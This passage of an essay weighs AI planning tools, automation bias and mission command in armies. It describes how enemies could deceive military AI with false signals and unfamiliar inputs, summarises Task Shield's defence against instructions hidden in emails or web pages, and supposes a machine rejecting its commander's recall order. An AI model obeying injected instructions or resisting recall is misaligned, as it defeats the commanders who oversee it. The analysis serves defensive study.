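The US Army tested another such planner, COA-GPT, at a large exercise in California in July 2026. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, calls communicating intent to machines across a team of soldiers and systems a major scientific hurdle (Army Research Laboratory, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026). The laboratory partly addresses this by letting leaders draw on a shared map. A drawing can show a machine where a battalion commander wants his companies,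 but he would still have to explain his purpose.

### More central control, or less?

Soldiers disagree about which style of command AI will encourage. Some expect it to favor detailed command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns of a drift into micromanagement at the expense of mission command. A general who can see every platoon on a screen may be tempted to direct each one. AI also makes detailed orders quicker to write. A staff that once needed hours to revise the timetable for thirty platoons could now do it in minutes, and revise it again an hour later.

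Others expect AI to strengthen mission command. Matei and Reed think it can reduce large volumes of data to the little that a leader in the field needs. According to a summary by the US Air Force's Air University, Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argued in a 2025 thesis that a shared, AI-supported picture of the situation lets subordinates act independently without losing track of each other. He also cautioned that the tension between autonomy and central control needs managing. Richards and Arrington expect smaller headquarters that can disperse more easily and are harder for an enemy to detect, though they warn that a small staff copes less well with losses. According to a March 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, centralised control couldn't keep up with events in Iraq and Afghanistan.

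Much of the disagreement depends on whether communications survive and whether AI gives subordinates the same understanding as headquarters or just a convenient extract. If an enemy jams the network, a general can't direct platoons however good his software is, so they will need to know his intent.

Matei and Reed prefer the extract. In one of their scenarios, set in Ukraine, AI interprets heat signatures in a ravine as a possible artillery position. A leader named Shevchenko requests a strike without seeing the full data, while analysts at headquarters keep studying the wider battle. This is fast, and it leaves the decision in the field. But Shevchenko can't tell what the software left out. Someone who controlled the software could get the ravine bombed without sending an order, and the strike would look like a subordinate's initiative.

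Berntsen and colleagues looked for evidence in an earlier wave of technology. They studied American troops at battalion level and below between 1989 and 1993, a period that includes the Gulf War, and considered four technologies:

- GPS, which let units navigate in terrain without landmarks
- SINCGARS radios, which resisted jamming and eavesdropping
- JSTARS, a surveillance system that gave commanders a near-live view of enemy positions
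- night-vision and thermal sights

The researchers treated selected doctrines, technologies and operations as key events. They gave each event a code of −1, 0 or +1 for its effect on the doctrine of mission command, and another for its effect on the practice of mission command. They then added up the codes to see how each total changed over time.

Technologies in the hands of tactical units mostly supported mission command, while networked technologies were associated with weaker trust between levels of command. Surveillance often gave senior commanders more information, but it risked leaving them and their subordinates with different understandings of the same battle. Better radios had a similar drawback, because headquarters expected units in constant contact to be available and to respond. The researchers think the Army's 1993 operations manual, which required knowing the commander's intent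 two levels up, fits this pattern.

The method is rather crude because every step counts the same. A minor convenience can cancel out a serious loss of trust, and a total of zero could mean either no effect or two large effects in opposite directions. The result also depends on which events the researchers chose and how they judged them. Still, it suggests a sensible way to distinguish AI tools, by who uses them. A tool that helps a company commander read her own drone's pictures gives her something to compare an order with, while one that shows her general the same pictures may mostly give him a reason to send her more orders.

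The Fort Polk orders could support either side. The brigade worked fast enough to leave its subordinate units two-thirds of the planning time. A company commander with that time can make her own plan and brief it back. Another brigade commander might spend the saved hours adding detail to the order. Armies that profess mission command often fail to practise it, so some commanders probably will.

### Deceiving the machine that informs the commander

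An enemy can also exploit AI without tampering with any orders. Two US Army officers, Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, argue in the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* that future deception will have to fool both commanders and the algorithms that inform them. Sensors have made it hard to hide an army, so the officers recommend feeding the enemy accurate but misleading data.

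The main modern example is the deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Allies couldn't hide the build-up in southern England, but they could make the Germans misread it. They used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents, and put General George Patton in command of an invented army. The Germans already expected an attack near Calais, and they held reserves there after the Allies landed in Normandy.

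Askew and Salinas also suggest making enemy commanders distrust their own AI. An attacker could flood it with false signals, present it with situations unlike its training data, or destroy the sensors that supply its data. Operation Corona's planners had hoped for a similar loss of trust between pilots and controllers.

If the enemy convinces a battalion's AI, and through it the battalion commander, that tanks are coming from the north, he will order the company commander to blow up the bridge. The order is genuine because he means it, which also makes it harder to catch than a false order. It will pass a source check, and it will pass a purpose check because the reason is one the company commander would normally accept. She can catch the mistake only if she can see that the road to the north is empty.

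A deceived AI might do more harm to a centralised force than to one that uses mission command. Askew and Salinas don't compare the two styles, but their Normandy example offers some support for this. Several of the German armoured divisions in reserve could move only with permission from Hitler's headquarters, which didn't release them until the afternoon of 6 June. A few deceived or hesitant people could therefore hold back a large force. Under mission command, a division commander near the beaches might have acted on what he could see for himself.

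That advantage disappears if the dispersed units all rely on the same AI picture, as McDonald's proposal might have them do. Mission command protects a force from this kind of deception only if its units also collect their own information and headquarters takes that information seriously when it contradicts the AI picture.

### The officer who reads the draft

People still approve orders, so a false order drafted by AI has to get past at least one officer. That officer may have automation bias, an undue willingness to accept what a machine produces. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes how over-trust can leave operators unable to detect a machine's errors.

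In March 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry concluded that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given the operators a wider view of the airspace, so they had little independent information to check the system's classification against. Automation bias contributed to the shootdown, but the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed too.

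Experience with AI may make people more prone to this bias before it makes them less so. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers may differ. If they don't, many people in an armed force that has just introduced AI to 2 million people are probably at the stage where they trust it most.

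Soldiers seem wary of taking direction from machines. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed robots than in one where a machine gave the directions. But this wariness wouldn't protect them against an AI-drafted order, because the order arrives in their commander's name.

Automation bias could hurt a detailed-command force more, because fewer people further down can catch what the officer at headquarters misses. Suppose he knows the commander's purpose under either style and spots 60% of the false drafts he reads carefully. Suppose too that recipients notice 60% of the remaining false orders under mission command and 15% under detailed command, as in the Bayes example, and that their chances don't depend on his. The share of false orders that somebody notices is then:

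| Drafts the officer reads carefully | Mission command | Detailed command |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 30% | 67% | 30% |

In the first row, the officer catches 54% of false drafts (0.9 × 60%). Under mission command, recipients notice 60% of the remaining 46%, which brings the total to about 82%. When the officer becomes careless, the share caught falls by about 14 percentage points under mission command and about 31 under detailed command. These figures are invented, and the gap between the two forms of command would largely close if the same AI had also written the intent.

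An officer could become more careless with a tool that makes few mistakes than with one that makes many. At Fort Polk the section chiefs caught the tool's errors because they "refused to treat AI output as validated". They also found errors regularly, which must have helped them stay suspicious. An officer who has read 200 good drafts in a row has less reason to read the next one closely, and he will usually be right to trust it. But a record of few accidental mistakes is no evidence of what the tool would do at a critical moment if it were compromised.

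Headquarters could test their officers during exercises by occasionally inserting a false task into a draft order and counting how often the officers approve it. The false tasks should be correctly formatted and feasible but not serve the commander's purpose. Officers who only look for wrong unit names and inverted phase lines would miss them.

### When the subordinate is a machine

Armies increasingly expect machines to receive orders as well as draft them. Hepworth and colleagues propose treating an autonomous vehicle somewhat like a subordinate under mission command. A person would decide what the vehicle should achieve and why, and the vehicle would work out how.

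Ratings credited to a 2020 work by Bunker cover how well machines can meet the principles of mission command. Machines get a "yes" for competence and risk acceptance and a "no" for mutual trust. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative all get "yes and no", depending on the context. Today's language models didn't exist in 2020, so the ratings may understate what machines can now do with an order in plain English. The "no" for mutual trust probably holds up better. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle, but it hasn't served with him for years and can't recognise when an order is out of character, as an old colleague might.

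Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any change that adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle briefs the mission back to him. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle asks for approval, but its message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's intent was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. He approves once the message reaches him.

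The story shows both the benefit and the danger of giving machines a purpose. A vehicle with a false intent would pursue it just as resourcefully when out of contact. Hepworth and colleagues expect that a machine could divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. A false intent could then spread through a whole group of vehicles without passing through a person who might find it odd.

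Nichols also wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates and give them intent. His evidence comes from a hobby project in his basement, where dozens of agents hunt for underpriced computer hardware, so it shows little about war. But he usefully points out that such agents have uneven abilities. In tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander therefore has to test separately whether an agent that can plan a river crossing will also notice an order that defeats the crossing's purpose.

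In 2025 Feiran Jia and colleagues published Task Shield, a purpose check for civilian AI agents. It checks whether each instruction an agent reads, and each action it proposes, serves the user's goal. This defends against instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 2% of attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed about 70% of its users' tasks.

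Like the enemy operator's message about the bridge, those hidden instructions come from outside and conflict with a goal the agent already has. A similar check could help a military vehicle reject a message from a stolen radio. The check would work much less well if a corrupt major or a compromised drafting system had set the goal, and the vehicle might then reject the battalion commander's attempt to call it back.
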